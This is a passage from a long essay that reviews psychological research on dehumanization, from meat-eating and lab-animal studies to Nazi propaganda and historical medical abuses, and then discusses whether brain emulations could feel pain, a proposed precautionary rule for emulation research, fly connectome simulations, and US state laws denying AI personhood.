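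Other psychologists objected that the definition was too narrow. According to Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018), in *Reply to Fincher et al*, these critics accepted that seeing less of a mind in someone makes it easier to harm them for gain, but thought broader kinds of dehumanization might still encourage punishment. Rai's team answered that a precise definition was a strength. The disagreement matters less for medical research than for massacres, since it concerns punishment, but historical cases can't always be classed as only harm for gain or only punishment. Gebhardt wanted evidence about a drug, and he also told the court that his victims were resistance members under sentence of death.

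### Denying minds to animals people use

Most people dislike harming animals but eat them. In *Don't Mind Meat?*, Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) proposed that people ease this conflict by thinking of the animals they eat as having less of a mind. In their first study, 63 meat-eating Australian students rated 32 animals. The less of a mind they thought an animal had, the more willing they generally were to eat it. But this could simply mean that people avoid eating clever animals.

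In the second study, 66 students rated a cow and a sheep on abilities such as feeling fear and making plans. The researchers described one animal as about to move to another paddock and the other as about to go to a slaughterhouse. The students rated the animal bound for slaughter slightly lower (4.08 against 4.30 out of 7).

The third study is the most informative about cause. The researchers told 120 students it was about consumer behaviour, and the students agreed they might have to eat meat. Each student rated a cow or a sheep. Later, with roast meat and apples on the table, each wrote an essay about how the other animal becomes meat. Half expected to eat the meat and half an apple. The students then rated the animal they had written about. The average rating fell from 4.31 to 4.03 among those expecting meat and hardly changed among those expecting an apple. Students whose ratings fell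 more also tended to feel less bad, though the link was weak.

Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, published their plan and then repeated the first two studies with 959 American meat-eaters. They replicated both results, though the effect of learning that an animal would become food was 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 in the original.

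However, both teams always showed the slaughter description second. People may give lower ratings the second time they fill in a form, which could explain some of the difference. The apple group in the third study suggests this effect is small, because those students also rated two animals and barely changed their answers. But Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat the third study, so the best evidence that expecting to eat an animal causes the denial still comes from 120 students.

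In an earlier related experiment, described in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) found that people who had just eaten dried beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals than people who had eaten nuts. The beef eaters also gave a cow lower moral status. People may therefore adjust their view of animals after eating meat as well as before.

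*Mindless furry test-tubes* (Vezirian, Bègue and Bastian, 2024) moved from food animals to laboratory animals, with four online studies of 3,405 people in total. In the first, described in Faunalytics' *Labeling Animals As Lab Subjects Changes Perceived Sentience*, participants reported which of 15 animal-tested products they used, then saw a picture of a rabbit in the wild or in a laboratory. They thought the laboratory rabbit had fewer mental abilities, such as feeling fear or pain. *People believe lab animals have less mental capacity than other animals*, the researchers' article in The Conversation, reports the same result with a hamster, a mouse and a beagle, and whether or not the animal was in pain.

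Being a research subject was enough to lower a rabbit's ratings, at least among people who had just thought about the products they used. Species can't explain the difference, because both animals were rabbits. However, the participants were consumers who benefited from the testing, and none of them had to carry it out.

Another team came closer to that situation by asking 145 members of the public to give a toxic drug to a fake laboratory animal in a realistic setting. *Non-significant results as for the association between heart rate variability, personality* reports no significant link between objectifying the animals and what people did. A sample of 145 could miss a small effect, but the result gives reason not to assume that a factor that lowers questionnaire ratings also changes behaviour.

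### What this predicts about researchers

If researchers behave like the students who expected to eat meat, they will see their subjects as having less of a mind once they have decided to use them. They should deny their subjects' minds more strongly when reminded of the suffering, and feel better for doing so. Bastian and colleagues suggest that people who harm animals every day, such as butchers, may come to see animals permanently as having less of a mind. The Japanese doctor who said he got used to vivisection may have changed in this way, but he may just as well have still recognised the suffering and stopped being upset by it.

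This complicates the use of dates as evidence, because even a label that appears shortly before the first experiment need not have caused the abuse. Suppose that a doctor decides in March to use prisoners, calls them "material" in an April letter and begins the experiments in May. The doctor may have adopted the word because of the decision, even though it came before the harm. To show that a ranking influenced the choice of subjects, a historian needs evidence from before the decision. Racial beliefs about syphilis pass this test at Tuskegee, because doctors held them decades earlier.

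The animal studies also suggest that the denial is usually partial. The students about to eat meat still rated the animal above the middle of the scale on average. A researcher could likewise believe that a prisoner felt slightly less than a colleague would and still know that the prisoner was in pain, as Rascher evidently did.

The evidence that people do the same to other human beings is mixed. Rai's pinprick experiment supports the idea, but three studies published by Brennan and colleagues in 2025 found no such effect when British people read about harm their own group was responsible for. One possible reason is that Brennan's participants had not chosen to do anything, whereas Bastian's had agreed to eat meat. If so, the denial depends on a personal decision, and researchers who plan and carry out an experiment would be more prone to it than citizens who only benefit from the research.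 That would fit Bastian's theory, but nobody in Bastian's or Brennan's studies had to decide whether to harm a real person.

### Counting words in Nazi propaganda

Landry and colleagues took the study of dehumanization outside the laboratory by counting mental-state words in texts from a society that committed mass murder. J. Weekly reports that they used software to analyse English translations of texts from 1927 to 1945, drawn from an archive kept by Randall Bytwerk of Calvin University in Michigan. The method relies on the assumption that writers who credit people with a mind will use words for what those people feel, want or think. Fewer such words in passages about Jews would then suggest that the writers credited them with less of a mind.

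Landry and colleagues say the decline in words for feeling before the Holocaust is consistent with the theory that dehumanization makes violence easier by weakening moral concern. They suggest that words for planning later increased because propagandists were by then portraying Jews as demons, cunning enough to be dangerous but less than human in character. They call this explanation speculation and describe the results as suggestive.

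The increase is a problem for the simplest version of the theory, in which perpetrators deny that their victims have minds at all and keep denying it while they kill them. It also has a more ordinary explanation. From 1941 Germany was at war with both the Soviet Union and the United States, and its propagandists blamed a Jewish conspiracy. Writers describing a conspiracy need words for planning, whether or not they see the conspirators as human.

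The archive also has gaps. Landry told Newsweek (2022) that much of the propaganda disappeared in the war and that even more remains untranslated. He was most concerned about the shortage of texts from 1927 to 1933, before the Nazis controlled the German press, because any decline has to be measured from those years.

Counting words for mental states also misses the open comparisons that most people notice in this material. A book from 1939 described Jewry as something that "grows and grows like weeds". The method would not register that comparison to plants, only whether the passage contained such words. A low count doesn't establish dehumanization by itself, because an article on crop prices might also contain few words for mental states without dehumanizing farmers.

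None of this shows what the camp doctors thought. Even if propaganda reduced sympathy for Jews, it cannot explain why researchers also used British commandos, or why Rascher first asked for "professional criminals" rather than Jews. Rai and his colleagues think comparing Jews to rats may mainly have reduced the German public's sympathy. If so, the propaganda could have contributed to the abuse by making outsiders less likely to object, without changing the doctors' minds.

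### Whether perpetrators believe their victims are less than human

Johannes Lang, who has written on violence in the Nazi camps, and the philosopher Kate Manne doubt that a failure to see victims as human explains such violence. Rai and colleagues draw on both when they point out that perpetrators humiliate people, stage trials for them and force them to watch each other suffer. Humiliation only works on someone with a sense of dignity, so a person who thought a prisoner was like a rat or a log would have no reason to try it.

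Manne's example is Elliot Rodger, who killed people in Isla Vista, California, in 2014 and said he was punishing women for ignoring him. He was angry because he knew women could choose whom to love and had not chosen him. Recognising their minds did not restrain him. The Hedgehog Review's *Who Do We Think We Are?* (2021) summarises her wider criticism that writers exaggerate how far recognising people as human leads us to treat them decently.

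In *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis*, Over (2020) raises similar doubts about the psychological research. She argues that even in the most extreme cases people do not treat their victims as they treat animals or objects, and that they deny victims some human qualities while crediting them with others. In a later reply to critics, she adds that dehumanization may explain less about harm than it first appears to.

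The research cases contain plenty of evidence for her view. Vonderlehr lied to the Tuskegee men about the purpose of the study, Cutler told psychiatric patients that infections were treatment, and naval staff threatened soldiers with court martial. Lies and threats like these made sense only because the victims could understand them. Unit 731 hid its experiments from the world, and Tanimura's expedition held a memorial service for the captives it had killed. Medical experiments also make use of the victims' humanity more directly than most violence does, because researchers choose human subjects who resemble the patients or soldiers who might benefit.

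But this last point concerns the body. A doctor can rely on a prisoner having human lungs while thinking that the prisoner's fear does not matter. Similarly, a liar expects to be understood but need not think he owes the other person the truth. Over's argument works well against the claim that researchers literally took their subjects for animals or things, but less well against the claim that they saw the subjects as human but credited them with less understanding or feeling.

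Defenders of the research say the weaker claim is the only one they ever made. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, accuse Over of attacking a "straw man" and ignoring much of the evidence. They hold that dehumanization is a matter of degree and involves seeing a person or group as less human than others. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, also think she exaggerates what researchers claim but welcome some of her questions.

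The reply is fair, since the experiments described here measured degrees, and few participants can have thought that a stranger or a cow had no mind at all. But a theory that counts any degree of denial as dehumanization is hard to test against history. If a doctor who ignores a prisoner's screams is dehumanizing him, and so is a doctor who lies to the prisoner to keep him calm, almost no document could count against the theory. Historians can avoid this problem by saying in advance which ability they think the researchers denied to their subjects. The Tuskegee letters, for example, fit a denial of agency but not of feeling.

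The philosopher David Livingstone Smith proposes that perpetrators see their victims as human and subhuman at the same time. He thinks this contradiction makes the victims seem monstrous, because a rat in human form is horrifying in a way that an ordinary rat is not. Cardiff University's *How Dehumanization Works* quotes American newspapers that described a Black man as a "Black beast" and an "incarnate monster". People don't call animals inhuman, so the newspaper writers must also have had the man's humanity in mind.

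Smith's account explains why people humiliate victims they also call vermin, and it fits the change that Landry's team found after 1941. It seems less useful for explaining abuse in medical research. The Tuskegee doctors described ignorant and gullible patients, not monsters, and Krugman described children he was helping. The account is also hard to disprove, because treating victims as human and treating them as animals both count as evidence for it.

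### From students to camp doctors

Brief experiments can show how a label affects people who have no strong views about the victim, no ideology to defend and no career at stake. Most of the participants in these experiments were probably ordinary people, so if a few words can change how they judge a stranger or an animal, language can influence people who aren't fanatics. Because participants were randomly assigned, the effect can't be explained by cruel people choosing cruel words.

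In Rai's third experiment, describing the stranger as John lowered average willingness to break his thumb by only 0.74 points on a seven-point scale. The average for John was still 3.90, very near the middle of the scale, so many people who knew his name and something of his character were prepared to say they would hurt him for $2 million. The payment was hypothetical, and their answers had no consequences for them.

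The effect on doctors could have been larger or smaller than in the laboratory, and no ethical experiment could settle which. German doctors had lived with racial propaganda for years, while a student hears one remark. But a student only clicks a number and never hears anyone scream. A doctor who hears screams might find it harder to keep denying that the victim feels pain. Doctors are also used to causing pain for a patient's good, which may have taught them to carry on through distress without contempt for the patient.

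In the comparison of historical cases, captivity explained more of the abuses than contempt did. In Bandura's experiment, the description of the victims had a stronger effect than shared responsibility. These findings are compatible because sharing responsibility is different from having a captive. All of Bandura's students believed they had power over people who could not see them, answer back or leave the experiment to complain. The experiment can therefore show how much an insult adds once people have that power, but not how much harm they would have done without it.

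## Whether an emulation could be a subject of experience

If a brain emulation cannot feel anything, calling it "mere software" wrongs nobody, even when people say it with contempt. Whether the phrase would lead to abuse therefore depends on whether an emulation could be abused at all.

The main arguments depend on the fact that an emulation copies the workings of a brain, so they don't carry over to chatbots.

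Some philosophers doubt that a mind must have experiences to matter morally. A post on Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, describes a hypothetical computer-based mind that is self-aware and has beliefs and desires but feels nothing. Its author suggests that it would still be bad to bring about something this mind dislikes. A reader objected that nothing can dislike anything without feelings. If the author is right, researchers could wrong an unfeeling emulation by frustrating its wishes, though they could not hurt it. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) proposes treating the deletion of an emulation's last copy as murder, whether or not it is conscious, because society would lose irreplaceable knowledge and experiences. That reason would not protect an emulation from painful experiments if the laboratory kept a backup.

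### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever does a certain job in the mind. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that in turn causes distress and avoidance. On this view it doesn't matter what the parts are made of if they do the same jobs, so a perfect emulation of a person in pain would be in pain. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that this conclusion doesn't follow without functionalism, because experience might depend on the physical material as well as the organisation.

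The philosopher David Chalmers popularised an argument that the brain's organisation is enough for consciousness. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, describes a version that ends with an emulation on an outside computer. Tiny devices take over from one neuron in a living brain. They send its incoming signals to the computer, which calculates how the neuron would have responded, and they pass that response on to its neighbours. The neighbours receive the same signals as before, so the person's behaviour doesn't change. The devices then replace the other neurons one by one. Once two connected neurons are both in the computer, the computer simulates their connection too. Eventually the whole brain runs as software, and the person's friends have noticed no change.

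The person was conscious at the start, and his consciousness then either vanished suddenly, faded or lasted throughout. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron among tens of billions ended it. If it faded, there was a stage at which he felt only a faint ache but screamed and sincerely reported agony. He would have been badly wrong about his own pain even though his reasoning was working normally. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe, which leaves the possibility that consciousness lasted throughout.

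The argument assumes that copying a neuron's signals leaves the rest of the brain working normally. This may require copying much more than electrical pulses, because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they aren't directly connected to. A more detailed emulation could include these chemical signals. It is harder to answer someone who accepts that consciousness fades.

Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* offers a related moral test. Suppose doctors copy you atom for atom while you are unconscious, and when you wake you can't tell whether you are the original or the copy. The two minds then deserve equal weight. Few people would dispute this for an atom-for-atom copy, but applying the test to an emulation assumes that the emulation has experiences, which is the point in dispute.

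### Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza start from ethics rather than from the nature of the mind. Their premises are that two beings can differ in moral status only if they differ in some relevant way, and that there could be artificial intelligences that don't differ from human beings in any relevant way. It follows that some possible artificial intelligences would deserve moral consideration similar to that owed to human beings.

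Schwitzgebel and Garza limit the relevant differences to psychological and social ones, partly because the well-known modern secular theories base moral status on things such as reason, pleasure and pain, and relationships. Anyone who wants to treat an emulation worse than a person must therefore name a difference of this kind. The fact that people built it isn't enough. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine parents who kill their healthy nine-year-old because they would rather buy a boat, and argue that he owed them his existence anyway.

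Copying is a more serious complication. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that if one being splits into five and one of the five dies ten minutes later, this is less tragic than the death of a being with no copies. Their point applies to death but not to pain, because having four copies elsewhere would not make an hour of pain hurt less.

None of this shows that an emulation would feel anything. Experience is a psychological property, so an opponent can accept the first premise and reply that emulations lack experience. Schwitzgebel and Garza also describe replacing a brain part by part, but they assume that each new part preserves consciousness, which Chalmers tries to prove. The artificial being in their conclusion might be something like a brain grown in a vat rather than a program on an ordinary computer.

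### Simulated storms

The philosopher John Searle observed that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anybody wet, and he saw no reason to expect a simulated mind to understand or feel. In his best-known example, a man in a room who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by looking up the characters in an enormous table. He seems fluent to people outside but understands none of the messages. An emulation would do much more than look up answers, but Searle thought that a program copying the pattern of a brain's neuron firings would still leave out the brain's power to produce a mind, so even a perfect emulation on a computer would only be a very good model. He did not think that only brains could be conscious, and as Schwitzgebel and Garza note, he saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't understand a language.

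Functionalists can reply that the storm example favours their opponents. A simulated pocket calculator really does add, because adding is a matter of organisation, while wetness is not. Neither example settles whether pain is more like wetness or more like addition.

Kanai and Ma (2026) develop this reply in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. A climate model represents a storm only because people interpret its numbers as pressure and wind. An emulation could be different if its internal states really affected one another as the brain's do. If a researcher altered the state that stands for one neuron, the states for the others would have to change as the other neurons would in the brain. Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness consists in this kind of organisation, anything that has the organisation is conscious, even if people call it a simulation. They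 don't claim to have proved that consciousness consists in this, nor do they claim that present digital systems have the right organisation.

### Integrated information theory

According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a physical property of certain systems, as mass is. A system has it to the extent that the whole constrains its own past and possible future states in ways that its separate parts do not. The theory's measure of this, called phi, is high where many parts influence one another in loops, as in the cerebral cortex, and zero where signals only pass one way.

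Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, apply integrated information theory to a computer that simulates every relevant neuron and synapse of a human brain. They compare it to a simulation of a giant star, which does not bend space-time around the machine. To judge whether the computer itself is conscious, they argue, one has to examine its physical parts, such as transistors. Each transistor interacts with only a few others, so they suspect that the machine would form many tiny systems with very low phi rather than one large conscious system. If they are right, a perfect emulation on a conventional computer could scream without anything in the machine having an experience like ours.

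*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes a small example that Findlay and colleagues later worked through. They analysed a standard computer simulating a simple integrated system and found that the computer's physical cause-and-effect structure was very different from the system's. This supports what Tononi and Koch suspected about computers, but only for someone who already accepts the theory.

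*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) holds that whether an emulation is conscious depends on its hardware. It allows that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious. If so, a laboratory could give an emulation the capacity for pain by moving it from an ordinary computer to brain-like chips, without changing anything it said or did.

Tononi and Koch disagree with Kanai and Ma largely about which causes count. Changing the stored state of one simulated neuron changes the states of the others. Kanai and Ma would count those stored states if they made a real difference to how the machine behaves, while Tononi and Koch consider the transistors instead.

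Tononi and Koch have some evidence from humans. When researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex of a conscious person, the response spreads widely in a complex pattern. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, the response stays local or becomes uniform. This fits their theory, but a functionalist would also expect the brain's organisation to change when a person loses consciousness, and everyone tested had a biological brain.

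Shanahan objects to Tononi's theory with a story in which somebody secretly replaces Tononi's brain with an emulation, tortures him and then restores the biological brain with its memories updated. According to the theory, Tononi felt nothing during the torture. Shanahan asks whether Tononi would go through it again for $10,000 if the memory were wiped first, and bets that nobody would agree. A refusal wouldn't refute the theory, because even a small doubt about it would be a good reason to refuse. The same doubt would also be a reason not to torture an emulation.

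Shanahan takes Tononi and Koch to believe that consciousness would fade during neuron replacement. Chalmers' argument has limited force against them, because they already accept some very surprising changes in consciousness. For example, they predict that if the fibres joining the two halves of a brain gradually stopped working, one mind would suddenly become two.

### Seth's argument from life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that experience probably depends on being alive. On his account, the brain's basic task is to keep the body alive by predicting and regulating conditions such as temperature and blood pressure, and emotions are closely tied to that regulation. Even single cells maintain themselves by constantly rebuilding their parts. A computer running an emulation would represent a metabolism in numbers without having one. Seth therefore thinks that even a perfect emulation would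 probably not be conscious.

Engineers could give the emulation a simulated body, but a simulated body keeps nothing alive, so the argument about the storm applies again. Seth does meet Kanai and Ma's demand that critics identify what the simulation lacks. He is also right that everything people confidently regard as conscious is alive. But those creatures also have nervous systems with the kind of organisation an emulation would copy. Nobody has yet been able to study that organisation in something that isn't alive, so observation can't show whether the life or the organisation is what matters.

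### Sandberg's proposal

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a rule for researchers to follow while the question remains unsettled. They should assume that an emulated system "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly, as quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* Researchers can follow this rule without believing that the emulation feels anything.

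If pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, researchers should treat pinching an emulated mouse's tail as cruel too. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. A virtual painkiller might change the equations so that the simulated neurons respond as if a drug had reached them. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports that he also wants researchers to ensure a high quality of life.

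Treating an emulated mouse like a real one does not protect it from all harm. Bostrom (2018) explains in *The Interests of Digital Minds* that researchers in the United Kingdom can get a licence to experiment on living mice after an assessment of the harms and benefits. He suggests adapting the rules under which researchers replace animals where they can, use fewer of them and reduce their suffering. For instance, a team might run most of its tests on a model with no pain system and give virtual painkillers in the rest.

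Some experiments would have to leave pain untreated. MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?* imagines testing a drug on an emulated hamster to find out whether it causes pain or nausea, and painkillers could spoil that result. Its author, Michael Cook, thinks rights for software are an absurd idea, and that this absurdity should make people question whether moral concern ought to depend on the capacity to suffer. He bets that such dilemmas will never arise, but gives no argument that an emulated hamster could not suffer.

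A human emulation would be entitled to much more under Sandberg's rule, because researchers need a human subject's consent. Sandberg warns that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that their makers would have a duty to look after. If doctors may not end the life of a person in the same condition, the laboratory may not delete the emulation either. The laboratory could end up with many "patients" it had no realistic chance of curing. According to Gizmodo, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger compared the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists had engineered to have mental deficits, and said the machines would have nobody to represent them on an ethics committee.

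Sandberg thinks reasoning alone will not settle whether software can suffer, and that researchers may have to build a human emulation and ask it whether it is in pain. But a perfect emulation would give the same answer as the original person whether or not it felt anything, because it would copy whatever causes the person's speech.

Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend not creating beings whose moral status is seriously disputable. People who wrongly deny that such beings are conscious may commit slavery and murder without realising it, while people who wrongly believe they are conscious may sacrifice human interests for things that have no interests. The moral status of a human emulation on a conventional computer would clearly be disputable, so under this policy nobody should build one until there is a much better theory of consciousness.

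### Putting numbers on the risk

Suppose a laboratory plans 10,000 runs of an emulation, each including an hour of what would be pain in the original. If there is a 20% chance that the emulation feels it, the expected harm is 0.2 × 10,000 × 1 = 2,000 hours of pain. The 20% could come from a 40% chance that functionalism is right and a 50% chance that this emulation is accurate enough, assuming that it feels nothing otherwise.

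The runs would cause either 10,000 hours of pain or none, depending on whether the emulation can feel pain. The expected figure of 2,000 hours is useful for comparing the risk with the work needed to avoid it. For example, if programmers could add a virtual painkiller in 40 hours without spoiling the results, those 40 hours of work could be weighed against 2,000 expected hours of pain.

| Chance that the emulation feels pain | Expected pain without the painkiller | Expected pain prevented per hour of programming |
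| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5,000 hours | 125 hours |
| 20% | 2,000 hours | 50 hours |
| 1% | 100 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 0.01% | 1 hour | 1.5 minutes |

Even at 1%, the painkiller looks like a good use of the programmers' time. Bostrom makes a similar point with two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and are about to release the gas when one of them hears what might be a knock from inside. It would be reckless to carry on just because the noise could have been the wind.

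The decision is harder if the experiment is about pain and the only precaution is to cancel it. Suppose cancelling would delay a treatment and cause patients 5,000 hours of similar pain. If the emulation has a 20% chance of feeling pain, going ahead would cause less expected pain than cancelling, but above 50% it would cause more. Regulators already weigh harms against benefits for living mice. For human subjects, the judges at Nuremberg made consent essential whatever the benefit. The calculation doesn't settle whether a being with a 20% chance of feeling pain should get a fifth of a person's protection or all of it, though under Sandberg's rule it would get all of it.

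A common objection is that sums like these let tiny probabilities determine policy. Suppose somebody claims a one-in-a-billion chance that recalculating a spreadsheet causes an hour of pain. If the world's computers do this ten trillion times, the expected harm is 10,000 hours, five times the figure for the laboratory. Office software would then be a more urgent problem than brain emulation. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging".

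One reply is that 20% is not a tiny probability, and people insure their houses against much less likely events. There are also serious theories on which an emulation would feel pain, whereas the probability given for the spreadsheet is made up. This reply supports the laboratory's calculation but leaves open what to do about small probabilities that have some basis.

Another reply is to ignore any probability below some limit, such as one in a million. But any limit is arbitrary, and a thousand risks each just below it could add up to one worth worrying about. It may be better to limit the burden of precautions instead, by taking easy ones against unlikely harms and requiring stronger evidence for burdensome ones. The virtual painkiller would clearly be an easy precaution, but somebody would still have to decide how much evidence is enough to cancel the pain experiment.

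## How law and the public class emulations now

No law currently makes anyone responsible for that decision. Ethics committees review experiments on volunteers and on many kinds of animals, but none has to review what a laboratory does to a program. This gap has mattered little so far because the most advanced emulations are rough models of a fruit fly's brain.

### What researchers have mapped and simulated

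Researchers have made a complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of only a few nervous systems. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can you run a brain from a map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, lists the earliest as the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and the fruit fly larva. In 2024, hundreds of researchers and volunteers finished mapping the brain of an adult female fly, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the contacts where neurons pass on signals. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain announced a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. It contains about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026).

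A map needs rules before it can compute anything. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in the female map the same simple equation. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives while some of the charge leaks away, and when the total reaches a threshold, it fires and starts again from zero. The strength of a connection is proportional to its number of synapses, so a connection with 20 synapses is four times as strong as one with five.

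The team then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons. Activity spread through several steps to the neuron that makes a fly stick out its proboscis, as a real fly does when it touches something sweet. The model also predicted which neurons in between would take part. Researchers activated the same cells in living flies and found that some predictions were right and others wrong. That is a good result for such a crude model, but feeding is a small part of what a fly does.

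Much of the model is guesswork. Nobody can measure the threshold of every cell, so the team used one value for the whole brain. The map doesn't show how strong the signal is at each contact, how contacts change as the fly learns, or what happens when the brain releases a chemical such as octopamine. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* adds that fly maps leave out electrical synapses, through which some neurons share signals directly. The maps also don't show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, so Shiu's team relied on a machine-learning program's predictions from the images. Zanichelli and colleagues require an emulation to reproduce the internal causes of behaviour, and by that standard this one is at best partial.

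In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. Its video shows a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the brain model came from Shiu's paper, and that Eon had not released the new part connecting the brain to a simulated body. Outsiders therefore couldn't run the whole system to see how much of the behaviour came from the fly's wiring and how much from the engineers.

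A mouse has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as the female fly's brain, and a human has about 86 billion. Nobody has a complete map of either brain, or the recordings needed to adjust and check a model of one. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, which announced the report by Zanichelli's team, counts a recording as whole-brain if it captures more than 95% of the neurons at once. No experiment had recorded that share of any animal's neurons in enough detail to separate each neuron's individual pulses. The team's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), names the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

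Mapping is getting cheaper. The summary puts the cost per neuron at about $16,000 in 1986 and projects that it will approach $1 by 2030. At that price, the wiring diagram of a human brain would cost about $86 billion, without any recordings. For the mouse, Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate of at least $7 billion and up to 17 years, mostly because people would have to correct the software's mistakes. It estimates that new methods of labelling and tracing neurons have since reduced this to about $100 million and five years.

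Eon says it will emulate a mouse within two years, which looks very optimistic if the map alone takes five. The Asimov Press essay forecasts a human emulation within the next few decades. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar date, but its estimate is not independent because it describes the same report, which one of the institute's scientists helped write.

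### Who counts as a research subject

The Common Rule, the main set of American rules on human research, defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information or biological samples. It applies to research that federal agencies carry out or pay for.

Suppose a federally funded laboratory wants to emulate Ruth, a dying volunteer. While she is alive, the team records her brain activity. She is a human subject, so a committee must approve the recordings and make sure she has consented. After she dies, the Common Rule doesn't cover slicing and scanning her brain because she is no longer a living individual, though other laws on the use of bodies still apply. The emulation may remember Ruth's childhood and answer to her name, but it is a program, and a court would have to read the word "living" very broadly for the rule to cover it.

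A committee might still have to review some of the work to protect other people. If the team asks the emulation about Ruth's husband, the answers could be private information about a living man. The committee would then have to consider his privacy, but not whether the questions upset the emulation.

Animal research laws have the same gap. The British Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act of 1986 and the European Union's 2010 directive on laboratory animals protect living vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses. The American Animal Welfare Act names several kinds of mammal and allows the government to add other warm-blooded animals, but excludes rats and mice bred for research. US Public Health Service policy covers live vertebrates in research the service funds. None of these would cover an emulation of any species.

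Animal research laws protect neither emulations nor living fruit flies. Popular AI describes hobbyists connecting models of the fly's wiring to video games and a Bitcoin trading program. They needed no permission to do this, and there is little reason to think that these models suffered. An emulated mouse would be the first clear test, because a British laboratory needs a licence to experiment on living mice but would not need that licence to run the same experiment on an emulated mouse ten thousand times.

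Researchers are required to replace animals where they can, so an inspector might even encourage a laboratory to use emulated mice. This would be a great improvement if emulated mice feel nothing, but if they feel pain, they would suffer in the animals' place and nobody would have to count it.

Laboratories could volunteer for review, and funders could require it. Lawmakers can also extend the definitions. The British Act originally covered only vertebrates, and ministers later added cephalopods.

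### State laws against AI personhood

Research law doesn't mention emulations, but some American states have started to legislate what artificial systems are not. Most of these laws and bills deal with legal personhood. On the dominant theory, as Liebman (2026) explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties. Corporations and ships are legal persons in this sense, so a legal person need not be able to suffer.

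| State | Position in 2026 | What the text does | Would it cover an emulation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Bars personhood for artificial intelligence and inanimate objects, among others | Probably |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Defines "person" in general terms, without a ban | Not expressly |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Bars government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood | Probably |
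| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | Excludes AI and software programs from "person" | Yes |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate | Would declare that AI systems are not persons | Probably |
| Ohio | Reported as pending in June | Would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar personhood | Yes, if human |
| Missouri | Reported as pending in June | Would declare AI systems nonsentient | Probably |
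| South Carolina and Washington | Reported as pending in June | Would bar personhood for a list of things that includes AI | Probably |

The entries for Missouri, South Carolina and Washington come from The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an opinion piece by Tony Rost, who directs an organisation called The Harder Problem. He counts North Dakota among the states that deny AI personhood, but Liebman shows that legislators removed the ban before passing the bill.

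Tennessee's wording is the clearest of the enacted laws. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), which tracks the bill, "person" no longer includes "a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine". An emulation is a software program, even if it has a person's memories. The law firm Orrick says the law also excludes AI from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person". The official summary mentions only "person", so it is uncertain whether the law covers the other terms.

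The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) leaves more room for argument because it does not define artificial intelligence. A lawyer for an emulation could say that its intelligence is natural and only the machine is artificial. The state could answer that the emulation is an inanimate object in any case. A judge would probably side with the state, since the legislators clearly meant to keep personhood for human beings and their organisations.

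The law can still protect a being that it denies personhood. Idaho's statute denying personhood also covers nonhuman animals, yet cruelty to a dog is still a crime there. A state could likewise say that emulations are not persons and still forbid anyone to torture them. Denying personhood also doesn't imply that a being lacks moral status, because a legislator may think that a dog matters for its own sake without wanting it to own property or bring a lawsuit.

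The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state" and forbid treating them as conscious or self-aware. Many people base moral concern on the capacity to suffer, so the bill would deny emulations the basis for a claim to protection. An emulation could still feel pain, but the statute would be an obstacle for any official who wanted to act on its complaint.

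The bill defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", including learning and problem solving. This definition fits a human emulation almost exactly but might not cover a fly emulation. In Ohio, Ruth's emulation could not marry or own anything, and the person responsible for running it would own whatever it produced. Its owner would have to report serious injuries it caused to people, but no one would have to report injuries to the emulation.

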